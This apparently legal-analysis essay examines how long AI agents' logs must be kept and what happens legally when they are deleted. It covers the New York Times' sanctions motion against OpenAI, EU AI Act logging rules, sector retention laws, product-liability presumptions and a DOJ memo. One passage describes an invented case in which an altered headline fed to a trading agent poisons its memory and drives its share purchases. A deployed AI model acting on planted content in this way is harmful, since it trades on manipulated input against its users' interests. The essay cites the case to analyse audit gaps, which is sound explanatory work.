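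The plaintiffs' evidence of intent is mostly what OpenAI told the court while it was deleting logs. The plaintiffs had asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing the logs. OpenAI replied in January 2025 that it had no existing way to save only those conversations, and said in March that building one would take at least several months. The plaintiffs say OpenAI already had search tools from Giraffe, an internal project that tested for regurgitation, and that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples quoted in the complaint. In early 2026, OpenAI said that it could not search all its outputs for any training data, and that Giraffe addressed a different question.

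If Wang accepts the plaintiffs' account, the case will resemble the one over Google's chats, in which a judge inferred intent from what Google chose to do after the lawsuit began. But even a false statement about search tools would not prove that OpenAI deleted logs to keep them from the plaintiffs, because its promise to delete users' chats had another obvious purpose, protecting their privacy.

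The plaintiffs rely on several powers of the court.

| Legal basis | Conduct they rely on | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 37(b), on disobeying court orders | Deletions after May 13, 2025, replaced logs and heavy redactions | OpenAI may not use the 20 million logs; the court finds that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying; OpenAI may not argue otherwise |
| Rule 37(e)(1), on prejudice | Loss of logs that OpenAI should have kept since December 2023 | The same |
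| Rule 37(e)(2), on intent to deprive | Deleting logs while denying that it could search them | The same, and the judge tells the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs |
| The court's inherent power | Misleading the court for two years | Any of these |

They also want their legal and expert costs, and want the jury to treat the findings as binding.

Rule 37(b) may pose the greatest risk to OpenAI, although it covers far fewer deletions. The decisions that the plaintiffs cite allow sanctions for disobeying an order through ordinary negligence. Rule 37(e)(1) does not require intent either, but a finding that lost logs "would have shown" copying is very close to an adverse inference, which does require intent. The court's inherent power is a weak fallback for lost data, because the committee that drafted Rule 37(e) meant the rule to replace that power in deciding when to impose such measures.

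To prove prejudice, the plaintiffs cite a decision under which a party needs only surviving evidence that "plausibly suggests" the lost data could have helped. Wang used a stricter test in the ChatExplorer ruling, when OpenAI complained about lost logs.

After the motion, Wang told the parties to propose a schedule for their replies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI responded on August 14, arguing that the plaintiffs had based their request on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterization of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions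 of dollars producing evidence.

Wang does not appear to have ruled on the motion. OpenAI's timeline of the case, which runs to October 30, 2026, lists no decision on it. On September 4, OpenAI asked Stein to decide the case in its favour without a trial, in *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### How far the case applies to agents

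OpenAI knew from the end of 2023 who was suing it and which logs they wanted, but the provider of the building firm's agent knew neither when its 30-day retention period ended. Even if Wang grants everything the plaintiffs ask for, the ruling will concern a company that deleted logs during a lawsuit.

Like the rejected job applicants, the news plaintiffs can prove much of their case from similar logs. If 0.006% of chats are relevant, a sample of 20 million should contain about 1,200 relevant ones. Losing a random 5% of the sample would leave about 1,140, and the estimated rate of copying would hardly change. By contrast, if the building firm's seller lost a random 5% of its logs, the firm would have a 5% chance of losing its best evidence and would otherwise lose nothing.

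Removing identities protects users in a case about averages, but it might also take the supplier's name and both account numbers out of the building firm's log of an agent changing that supplier's bank details. The firm could consent to releasing its own records with the names left in, so the privacy objection would be much weaker than it was for strangers' chats.

The part of the motion most relevant to agents concerns the API logs. These expire by default, so the plaintiffs' theory about why users delete chats doesn't apply to them. If the court rules that OpenAI should have suspended its 30-day limit on keeping API logs when the Times sued, providers would know what to do with agents' logs once a claim arrives, but not how long to keep them before then.

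By their own count, the news plaintiffs needed at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings to get even this far. The timber supplier could not afford that much litigation over one unpaid invoice. A small claimant would do better to seek a narrow order for one account, like the one Jane Doe got in San Francisco.

The plaintiffs' proposal to search logs before deleting them could be more useful to small claimants than the sanctions. An agent's tool calls, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, are easier to search than prose because they have a fixed format. If one customer complained that a flaw in the agent had misdirected a payment, the agent's seller could search the past month's sessions for similar changes, save those sessions and delete the rest. If courts expected companies to use the search tools they already have, some evidence would be saved for customers who had not yet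 noticed their losses.

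## Laws that set a minimum period for keeping logs

The duty to preserve starts with a dispute, so it doesn't protect a log that expires before anyone complains. A minimum retention rule is a law or regulation that requires a company to keep a type of record for a stated time, whether or not anyone expects a claim. If such a rule had required the seller of the building firm's agent to keep payment logs for a year, the log would still have existed when the real supplier called on day 120, and nobody would have needed to argue about what the seller should have foreseen on day 30.

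Minimum retention rules require companies to keep a whole category of records, such as securities orders, for a fixed time. Regulators, rather than opponents in a lawsuit, usually enforce these rules. Jones Walker's *Ephemerality And Managing Records In The Age Of AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats ordinary retention schedules, industry record rules and litigation holds as separate obligations. All of them can apply to one log. If a customer complains in the last week of the statutory period, the company has to keep that customer's log after the period ends.

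No US federal statute sets a general minimum period for keeping AI agents' logs. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest, but its log rules cover only some uses of AI and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and three of its articles deal with the logs of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text, the logs must cover events that help to identify when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, to monitor the product after it goes on sale, or to let the deployer watch how it operates.

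The Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for known faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider must work out what to record from the purposes of logging. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the log provisions prescribe no fields for tool calls, writes to an agent's memory, or delegation, in which one agent hands part of a task to another.

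Article 12 doesn't mention prompts or reasoning traces. The provider of an agent that screens job applicants could log each application, the score and the time, and argue that this is enough. A regulator could reply that nobody can tell whether the agent is discriminating without seeing how it evaluated each application. The wording allows both readings, and technical standards will probably have to settle the question.

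Article 19 sets how long providers must keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) does the same for deployers. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law specifies otherwise. "Provider" has a broader meaning here than elsewhere, because the Act uses it for whoever puts the AI system on the market under its own name. A company that sells a screening agent is therefore its provider, even if OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model inside it.

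Each party has to keep only the logs under its control, so when a seller stores nothing under zero data retention, the duty falls on the employer that runs the agent. If the employer never switched on its own logging, there may be no log at all. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require the parties to keep what it recorded. None of these articles clearly requires anyone to turn recording on, although a seller could require it in its instructions, which deployers must follow.

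A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, can penalise a breach for up to five years after it happens, but the minimum period for keeping the logs that might prove it is only six months. The Act also makes providers keep their technical documentation for ten years, so the record of how a system was meant to work can outlast the record of what it did.

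The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. Less than a month before that date, legislators adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not amend the three log articles.

| High-risk system | When the log duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | December 2, 2027 |
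| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Machinery | Through separate rules that the Commission must write, by August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

The exemption in the fourth row could cover many agents. An employer that starts using a screening agent in 2026 may have no duty to keep logs under the Act as long as the agent's design doesn't change significantly. Sellers often change the underlying model, and it is debatable whether a new model is a significant change in design or just an update.

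### Whether a general-purpose agent is covered

The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so an agent is not high-risk merely because it acts on its own or handles a lot of money. Of the agents discussed so far, only the screening agent is clearly high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. An exception for narrow procedural tasks might cover an agent that sorts applications by date, but it does not cover systems that profile people.

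The building firm's bookkeeping agent falls outside the list in Annex III because paying a supplier isn't a listed use. The coding agent that wrote the faulty page for tenants is also outside it. An agent that books medical appointments and cancels the wrong scan probably is too, since Annex III mentions emergency triage but not ordinary scheduling. The AI Act sets no minimum period for keeping the logs of agents outside the list.

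General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Suppose a manager at a European company tells a browser agent that staff normally use to book travel to read 200 CVs and rank the applicants. The vendor did not sell the agent for hiring. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk is legally its provider. The company may then owe all of a provider's duties, from risk management to keeping logs. A single prompt may not count as changing the intended purpose, but using the agent this way for every vacancy probably would.

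Article 25 requires the original provider to help the new provider with documents, known weaknesses and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough to specify this. The company would then have to keep six months of logs from an agent that may keep them for only 30 days by default, with no right under the Act to the original provider's help.

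The amendments mention agents by name once, in a new annex that lists categories of AI for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. One of its codes covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". So legislators expected some agents to need certification, but the code does not make any agent high-risk.

The AI Office's new powers come closer to covering general-purpose agents. It now supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which seems to include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It can order the operators of these systems to retain all the data it considers necessary to assess their compliance with the Act. Like a litigation hold, such an order can't recover logs that have already been deleted. The power also doesn't cover a bookkeeping agent that one company builds on another's model. The AI Office may use the data it collects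 only for the purposes of the Act, so an injured customer can't count on getting the Office's copy. But the company would still have its own copy, which a court could order it to produce.

The big model developers have accepted a longer period for serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, signatories keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. This helps only if someone recognises the incident before the default retention period ends.

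### Rules for particular industries and places

Several other rules apply to AI agents although they were not written for them. These rules differ most in what they cover. A law that requires the result of an agent's work to be kept for years may not require any record of how the agent produced it.

| Rule | Who must keep records | Minimum period | Prompts and reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
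| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 6 months | Not named; depends on which events count as relevant |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | 3 years for orders and business communications, 6 for ledgers | Messages to clients are covered; prompts are uncertain; reasoning is not named |
| EU financial markets regulation (MiFIR), Article 25 | Investment firms | 5 years | No, only data on orders and transactions |
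| California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions | Employers with five or more employees | 4 years | Probably both, as data that goes into or comes out of the system |
| US federal equal employment rules | Private employers with 15 or more employees | 1 year | Only if they count as hiring records |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Companies that make or use systems for major decisions, such as hiring and lending | 3 years | Records that show compliance, which may not include the log of a single decision |
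| China's Cybersecurity Law | Anyone who operates a network | 6 months | Not named; covers logs of network operation and security events |

California's rule is the most useful one for a claimant. It took effect in October 2025 and covers both the data that an automated system uses in an employment decision and the data that results. This includes an applicant's CV, the employer's instructions, the agent's score and, arguably, a reasoning trace. Employers must keep the data for four years, which is longer than the three years an applicant normally has to complain to the state's civil rights agency. If the employer with the biased screening agent were in California, the records of the first applicants it rejected should still exist when the pattern appeared eight or nine months later.

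The employer has to be able to get those records, but it may rent the screening agent from a vendor that calls a model through an API and keeps nothing after 30 days. The regulation applies to the employer even if its contract doesn't give it the logs. It needs to arrange an export before the first applicant is rejected, because if it first learns of the rule from a lawsuit, the data will already be gone.

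China's minimum period is as short as the EU's but applies to more agents, because it does not depend on risk. A company that runs a bookkeeping agent there must keep network logs, just as a shop with a website must. Those logs would help to show when the agent connected to the bank, but would contain little about why it accepted the new account number.

In finance, regulators enforce record rules even when no customer has been harmed. According to Jones Walker, the SEC imposed $63.1 million in penalties on 12 firms in January 2025 for failing to preserve messages. Those cases did not involve AI, but a brokerage whose agent writes to clients has to keep the agent's messages too, and the SEC may be no more lenient about them than about messages on a trader's phone.

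*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented trade to illustrate a gap in order records. On day 1, somebody feeds a trading agent an altered headline that says the chip maker Nvidia has received an upgrade, and the agent stores a note that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5, and a loss on day 9 leads to a review. The records that brokers already keep would show the times and amounts of both purchases, but not the headline or the fact that the agent read its note before each order.

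Conventional trading software caused less of a problem because investigators could read its logic in the code, and the same version did the same thing given the same inputs. A record of the order was therefore often enough to work out the reason for it. An agent's code doesn't contain its reasons, and the agent may decide differently given the same inputs. Ren and colleagues conclude that the audit trail still shows what an agent ordered but no longer shows why.

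US banking regulators have not filled the gap. In April 2026 they replaced their long-standing guidance on managing the risks of financial models, but the new version excludes generative and agentic AI, which they considered too new and fast-changing.

The same thing happens in the building firm's case. Tax law makes the firm keep its invoices and payment records for years, but those records were unlikely to be lost, and the bank has its own copy. None of these rules clearly protects the record that disappears after 30 days.

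### When the deployer is a government agency

Public records laws set stricter default rules for government agencies that use AI than most companies face. A US federal agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. This rule covers an AI agent's log only if the log is a federal record.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which it sent to agencies on August 21, explains that AI materials often aren't federal records. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. Under the Federal Records Act, information is a record only if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and it is preserved or worth preserving as evidence of what the agency did. The National Archives tells agencies to ask, among other things, whether they relied on the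 material in making a decision, circulated it or stored it in their own systems.

A prompt is likely to be a record if an employee saves it in an agency system and either shares it or uses it for official purposes. An agency has not necessarily "received" text that exists only on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude. An audit trail logs everything employees type into an AI tool and everything they get back. It becomes a record when, for example, the security department pulls part of it to investigate an employee, but not just because the agency keeps it.

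A minimum retention rule is valuable for late-discovered harms because it protects logs that nobody has looked at yet. Under the guidance, however, an unexamined audit trail is probably not a record, so an agency could delete it without an approved schedule. If an AI agent makes a mistake that nobody notices, its log is therefore among the least protected.

Some AI materials that count as records may not last long. A "transitory" record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation. The agency can destroy it as soon as it is no longer useful. An "intermediary" record is one used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it as soon as it has produced the later one.

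The guidance lists five common uses of AI: answering questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising text. None of them involves an agent that takes actions, so applying the guidance to agents requires some guesswork. Suppose a benefits agency has an agent read an applicant's file, look up past earnings in a database and draft a refusal, which an official signs. The refusal letter is a record, but the National Archives leaves each agency to decide whether to keep the agent's log. An agency could argue for keeping the log because it relied on the contents to make a decision, and the guidance requires record policies to protect the legal rights of people affected by government actions. It could also argue for deleting the log because the log never left the vendor's platform, or was only an intermediary step towards the letter.

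The first reading seems to me to fit the guidance's purposes better, but the second is easier and cheaper to follow. Many benefits laws set much shorter deadlines for suing the federal government, but the general deadline is six years, so a log deleted when the letter goes out may still be needed long afterward.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, an article on the legal site Just Security, argue that agencies that create no records of their dealings with AI effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. Marcum (2026) complained in a social media post that the public seems to have had no chance to comment on the policy. LoMonte (2026), in *Data Deserts and the Duty to Document*, points out that the problem also affects freedom-of-information requests, because the laws entitle people to documents rather than information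 and so don't help when an agency wrote nothing down. LoMonte proposes a duty to create certain records.

The National Archives has a reasonable argument. Rough notes that an official never circulates have long counted as personal files, and an employee's exploratory questions to a chatbot are much like rough notes. The comparison works less well for agents, because an official who discards notes can still explain the decision later, whereas an agent's log may be the only account of how it reached the refusal.

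A US Army memo, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), told the owners of AI systems to keep prompts and AI-generated content as official records. North Carolina's retention schedules for public records also cover prompts and outputs, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. A separate law covers the president's records. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's AI use.

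The guidance sets no policy on discovery in lawsuits. Once an agency reasonably anticipates a suit over a refusal, it must preserve the agent's log whether or not the log is a federal record.

### What a breach is worth to someone who sues

An injured person can rarely sue someone just for breaking a retention rule. In *Touche Ross & Co. v. Redington* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that private parties cannot sue for damages under the section of securities law that requires brokers to keep records. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980), it held that private parties cannot sue under the Federal Records Act to recover government documents that an official has wrongly removed. The EU AI Act provides for fines but gives injured people no right to compensation, so in Europe they have to seek it under product liability and national law.

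Breach of a retention law may still help a person prove a claim they already have. The leading case is *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001). Robert Byrnie applied for a part-time job teaching art at a Connecticut high school. The school hired a woman instead, and he sued for sex discrimination. Members of the selection committee had destroyed their ballots and notes, although a federal regulation required schools to keep hiring records for two years.

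The Second Circuit held that the regulation could itself create a duty to keep the papers, even if nobody could have foreseen a lawsuit when the school board's committee threw them away. The duty applied only if the claimant belonged to the group that the rule was meant to protect. Byrnie did, because a rule about hiring records exists largely for the benefit of applicants. The court allowed an inference that the missing papers would have hurt the board's case, and this, together with Byrnie's other evidence, was enough to revive the discrimination claim.

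*Byrnie* would be a strong precedent for agents' logs. A rejected applicant in California could point to the four-year rule, show that the employer deleted the screening agent's log after 30 days, and ask for an inference without proving that the employer expected a complaint. The timber supplier would have more trouble, because a tax rule that happened to cover payment logs would exist to help tax inspectors rather than suppliers.

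For electronic records in federal court, however, Rule 37(e) has removed most of this advantage since 2015. The rule applies to information that a party should have kept because of litigation. The committee that drafted it explained in its note that a party with a separate duty to keep information did not necessarily have to keep it for the lawsuit, and that breaking the separate duty does not by itself prove that the party's efforts to preserve evidence were unreasonable. The applicant would also have to prove that the employer intended to deprive them of the log's use in the lawsuit before the judge could tell the jury to hold the missing log against the employer.

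The older standard survives in the Second Circuit for evidence that isn't electronic, which leads to an odd result. If a committee of teachers shreds its paper ballots in breach of the regulation, a rejected applicant can probably still rely on *Byrnie*. If the school replaces the committee with an agent and the agent's log expires in breach of the same regulation, the applicant has to meet the harder test.

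The breach is still relevant under Rule 37(e). An employer can't easily call deleting logs after 30 days an ordinary business practice when the law required it to keep them for four years. If its lawyers had told it about the requirement and it kept deleting them anyway, that is evidence of intent, but a company that had never heard of the requirement would look careless instead. The applicant can also argue that the regulation was written because rejected applicants sue, so it put every employer on notice of such suits. Rule 37(e) does not bind state courts, so they can follow *Byrnie* for electronic records too.

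Minimum retention rules help claimants mainly when companies obey them. An employer that keeps its screening logs for four years will still have them if an applicant complains ten months after being screened. From then on, the ordinary duty to preserve evidence applies to those logs.

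## Rules that turn a missing log against the party that should have it

A law can let companies delete their logs and still protect the people their agents harm. If a deleted log makes it impossible to tell whether the agent was at fault, the law can decide that point against the company. Laws usually do this with a presumption, which makes a court treat a fact as true until the other side disproves it. A presumption can apply even if the company did not mean to hide anything, unlike the adverse inference that federal judges use as a sanction for lost electronic evidence.

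### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause, even if they were careful. EU countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that go on the market from that day. Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give a start date one day later, but legislators corrected the date in May 2026.

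The 1985 directive still governs older products, and it has no counterpart to the new rules on disclosing evidence. A seller could argue that an agent it launched in 2025 stays under the old law no matter how often it updates the software. A claimant could reply that a large enough update creates a new product.

Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its opening recitals, which explain the law's purpose, extend this to AI systems and to software that customers use over the internet, and treat the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so a claimant may be able to sue both the company that sold an agent and the company whose model runs inside it.

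Suppose a patient in Spain uses an appointment agent that first went on sale in January 2027. In March 2027 the agent wrongly cancels a follow-up scan, and in May 2028 a doctor finds a tumour that the scan would have caught. The patient sues the agent's seller. Normally the patient would have to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

Under Article 9, once the patient has shown enough to make the claim plausible, perhaps with the hospital's record of the cancellation, the court must on request order the seller to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order has to be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the seller to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the evidence is thousands of lines of tool calls. The seller can ask for the patient's evidence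 too.

Article 10 then sets out when the court presumes what the patient would otherwise have to prove.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the cancelled scan |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence that Article 9 required | The product is defective | The seller still has the log but withholds it |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective | Unlikely, because no rule clearly requires this agent to keep a log |
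| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product is defective | The agent cancelled every appointment in the calendar for no reason |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | A late diagnosis after a cancelled scan |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | The log is gone, but the hospital's records point to the agent |

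The seller can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the patient cancelled the scan by hand.

The deadlines allow for harms that surface late. The patient has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. Under *Norgart*, the period in California can start before the claimant knows whom to sue.

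The long-stop is ten years from the day the product went on the market (here, January 2037), or 25 years if the injury was latent (January 2052). Because the ten years run from that date, a patient whose scan the same agent cancelled in 2035 would have only about two years to claim, unless the injury was latent. Ten years is about 120 times as long as a 30-day retention period and 20 times as long as the AI Act's six-month minimum, so companies that delete logs on any ordinary schedule will have to defend many of these claims without them.

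### Whose losses count

Most of the losses described so far fall outside the directive. It compensates only natural persons, so neither the building firm nor the lettings company whose portal leaked its tenants' documents could use it. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover money sent to a fraudster or a job that an applicant didn't get. The tenants could not claim merely because somebody copied their passports, since copying doesn't destroy or corrupt data.

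A second law would have covered more claims. In September 2022, on the same day that it proposed the new Product Liability Directive, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. Companies as well as individuals could have brought claims under it, for any kind of damage that national law compensates, including discrimination. A rejected applicant could have asked a court to order the provider or user of a high-risk screening agent to disclose evidence, in some cases before suing. The court could also have ordered the company to preserve that evidence. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

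The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims like the applicant's therefore still depend on each country's rules of evidence.

### A log deleted before anyone asked for it

If the appointment agent's seller deletes the log after the court orders disclosure, it has clearly failed to disclose, and the court will presume a defect. The outcome is less clear if the seller deleted the log on day 30, more than a year before the patient knew that anything was wrong. No court has yet interpreted the new text, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

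The seller argues that Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which a log that no longer exists is not, so it has disclosed everything required. The recitals support this. They allow a court to make a defendant create new documents, but only by compiling or classifying available evidence. Under the recitals, the presumption is also an incentive to obey a disclosure obligation, which cannot make a company hand over a log it deleted a year earlier.

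The withdrawn proposal also helps the seller's case. It would have given courts an express power to order companies to preserve evidence, while the Product Liability Directive, proposed on the same day, refers only to disclosure. Legislators could therefore have required companies to keep evidence for ten years in case of a lawsuit if they had wanted to. The directive also leaves in place the privacy laws that push companies to delete personal data.

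The patient can reply that this reading defeats the purpose of Article 9, which is to correct the imbalance between a manufacturer that knows how the product works and an injured person who doesn't. If deletion on a timer is a complete answer, a seller that deletes its logs this way will never face the presumption, and will be better off than one that kept its log and refused to produce it. Article 9 also doesn't specify the date on which the evidence has to be at the defendant's disposal.

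The seller probably has the stronger argument. The word "disposal" does not readily imply a general duty to keep records, and Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes the duty even more narrowly, as covering evidence in the defendant's possession. That may be too narrow, since a seller with a contractual right to export the model provider's copy arguably has that copy at its disposal too.

The patient has a stronger argument under the presumption in the last row of the table, which doesn't depend on why the evidence is missing. It applies when proof is excessively difficult "in particular" because of technical or scientific complexity, so other causes, such as a deleted log, may also count. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under them, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make the case harder to prove.

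The patient still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The hospital's record might show that the cancellation came through the agent's connection at 3 a.m., and the seller's complaint file, which Article 9 does cover, might contain similar cases from other patients. Without either, the patient has only a suspicion, and the claim fails because the log is missing.

Once the AI Act's log rules apply, the seller of a high-risk agent that was never able to keep a log would face the presumption of defect in the second row. The recitals give a product without the means to log its operation, where the law requires them, as an example of breaking a safety rule. The example doesn't cover an agent that can record events but whose seller deletes the records too early. That seller would have broken the AI Act's minimum retention period, but the claimant would have to persuade the court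 that a rule about storing logs is a product safety rule.

### Missing hospital records and a missing lifeguard

US state courts have faced a similar problem with medical records. A patient under anaesthetic can't describe the operation, so the surgeon's report serves much the same purpose as an agent's activity log.

Gregoria Valcin asked to be sterilised after the birth of her fifth child, and a surgeon at Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami operated on her in May 1978. About a year and a half later, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy nearly killed her, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Valcin v. Public Health Trust of Dade County*. The question was then how the surgeon had performed the operation, but there was no adequate report of it.

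In 1987 the Florida Supreme Court allowed a presumption that a surgeon was negligent if the judge finds that a missing record actually hinders the patient's ability to make a case, and if the record is missing through the hospital's negligence. According to LexPlug's *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin*, the court refused to make this presumption impossible to rebut, even for deliberately missing records, because that would violate due process.

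The strength of the presumption was just as important. The Florida Statutes' *Classification of rebuttable presumptions* (2025) divides presumptions into two types. One disappears once the opposing party offers credible evidence against it. The other moves the burden of proof to that party, which must then persuade the jury. The Florida court chose the second type because, under the first, a surgeon could always testify that the operation went normally, leaving the patient with no report and the burden of proof.

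The same would happen with agents. An engineer could testify that the bookkeeping agent normally displays both account numbers when it asks for approval. That testimony would end the weaker presumption, even though the engineer had never seen the session in dispute.

The Supreme Court of Alaska adopted the Florida approach in *Sweet v. Sisters of Providence in Washington* (1995). Jacob Sweet, a newborn, was admitted to Providence Hospital in Anchorage with an infection in January 1986. About 26 hours later he had a prolonged seizure, and he was left with severe brain damage. His parents said they had reported stiffening spells to the nurses all afternoon, but his doctor recalled hearing much less. That day's nursing notes, the medication sheet, and the temperature and feeding charts were missing.

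The trial judge made the hospital prove that it had not been negligent, but left the parents to prove that any negligence had caused the injury. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have put both burdens of proof on the hospital, unless the jury found that the hospital had an excuse for losing the notes. The missing notes would have been evidence on causation too. Without them, for example, nobody could tell how long the baby's drip had been out of action before a nurse noticed.

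The parents still lost, because the jury found that the hospital had proved it was not negligent and so never reached causation. Many other records had survived, including laboratory results and the doctors' notes, and the hospital and the doctors called eleven physicians as experts against the parents' five. A presumption decides who loses when there is too little evidence to settle the question, and here the jury thought there was enough to clear the hospital.

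The court also noted that the same approach applies when a doctor breaches a duty to create a record. This is relevant to zero data retention, where the usual defence is that no log ever existed.

These decisions don't depend on whether the hospital expected a lawsuit, which makes them more useful for late-discovered harms than the duty to preserve. But they do depend on fault, and losing notes is a fault because the law and the medical profession require hospitals to keep them. Nobody has imposed a similar duty on the seller of a bookkeeping agent. A court could hardly call the seller negligent for deleting a log it was free to delete, so the *Valcin* presumption would probably help only where a minimum retention rule already applies.

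When state law governs a claim, federal courts generally follow the state's presumptions. In *Nayokpuk v. United States of America* (2012), a mother asked a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska to apply the presumption from *Sweet*. A claimant with a missing agent log could argue that this route avoids the intent test in Rule 37(e), which governs lost electronic records in federal court. The defendant would respond that the presumption is effectively a sanction, so the rule still applies.

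California has a different line of cases, in which the missing evidence is a witness. In June 1961 the Haft family stayed at the Lone Palm Hotel in Palm Springs, and the father and his five-year-old son drowned in the pool. A statute required the hotel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign warning that there was none, and the hotel did neither. Nobody saw what happened. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), the Supreme Court of California held that once the family had shown the breach, the hotel had to prove that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths. The court ordered a new trial because the first one had not made the burdens of proof clear.

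In *Haft*, a lifeguard might have saved the swimmers and would also have been a witness, so the breach that created the danger also removed evidence of what happened. An approval step in an agent's software likewise gives a person the chance to stop a payment and records what that person saw. If a law required human approval for changes to bank details and a seller left the step out, *Haft* would support making the seller prove that approval wouldn't have prevented the loss.

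An ordinary log is a weaker case because it records the harm without preventing it. The comparison works better if a person or an automated monitor was supposed to check the log while the agent worked.

*Haft* is also a narrow exception, which applies only when negligence makes causation practically impossible to prove, according to Advocate Magazine's *The case of the missing evidence*. The article explains the exception by the defendant's better access to the information. In the Supreme Court of California's *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400*, a delivery worker assaulted at an apartment complex lost because she could not show that better security would have prevented the attack. California courts have also shifted the burden of proof where a defendant kept poor records, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence*, which cites a 2008 case against the uniform company Cintas.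 That is closer to the situation of a company with no agent logs, though a law requiring the records again helps the plaintiff.

### What federal prosecutors will ask about AI records

US prosecutors may now ask companies to explain missing AI records. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider these programs, the controls a company uses to prevent and detect crime, when they decide whether to charge the company and what settlement to accept.

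In a memo, Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of its people, and of what the AI system did. The fullest report of the memo is Robinson (2026), *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. The memo gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine, asking whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use and whether the company kept other evidence. It also suggests asking whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

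Suppose a clinic's billing agent spends eight months charging a government health program for long consultations when the visits were short. This may be fraud if a manager told the agent to do it, or an expensive mistake if the agent misread the fee codes. The bills would look the same either way, but the prompts would differ. If the clinic had arranged for its provider to store nothing, and stored nothing itself, it would have trouble showing prosecutors which happened. Under the memo, they could count that against its compliance program.

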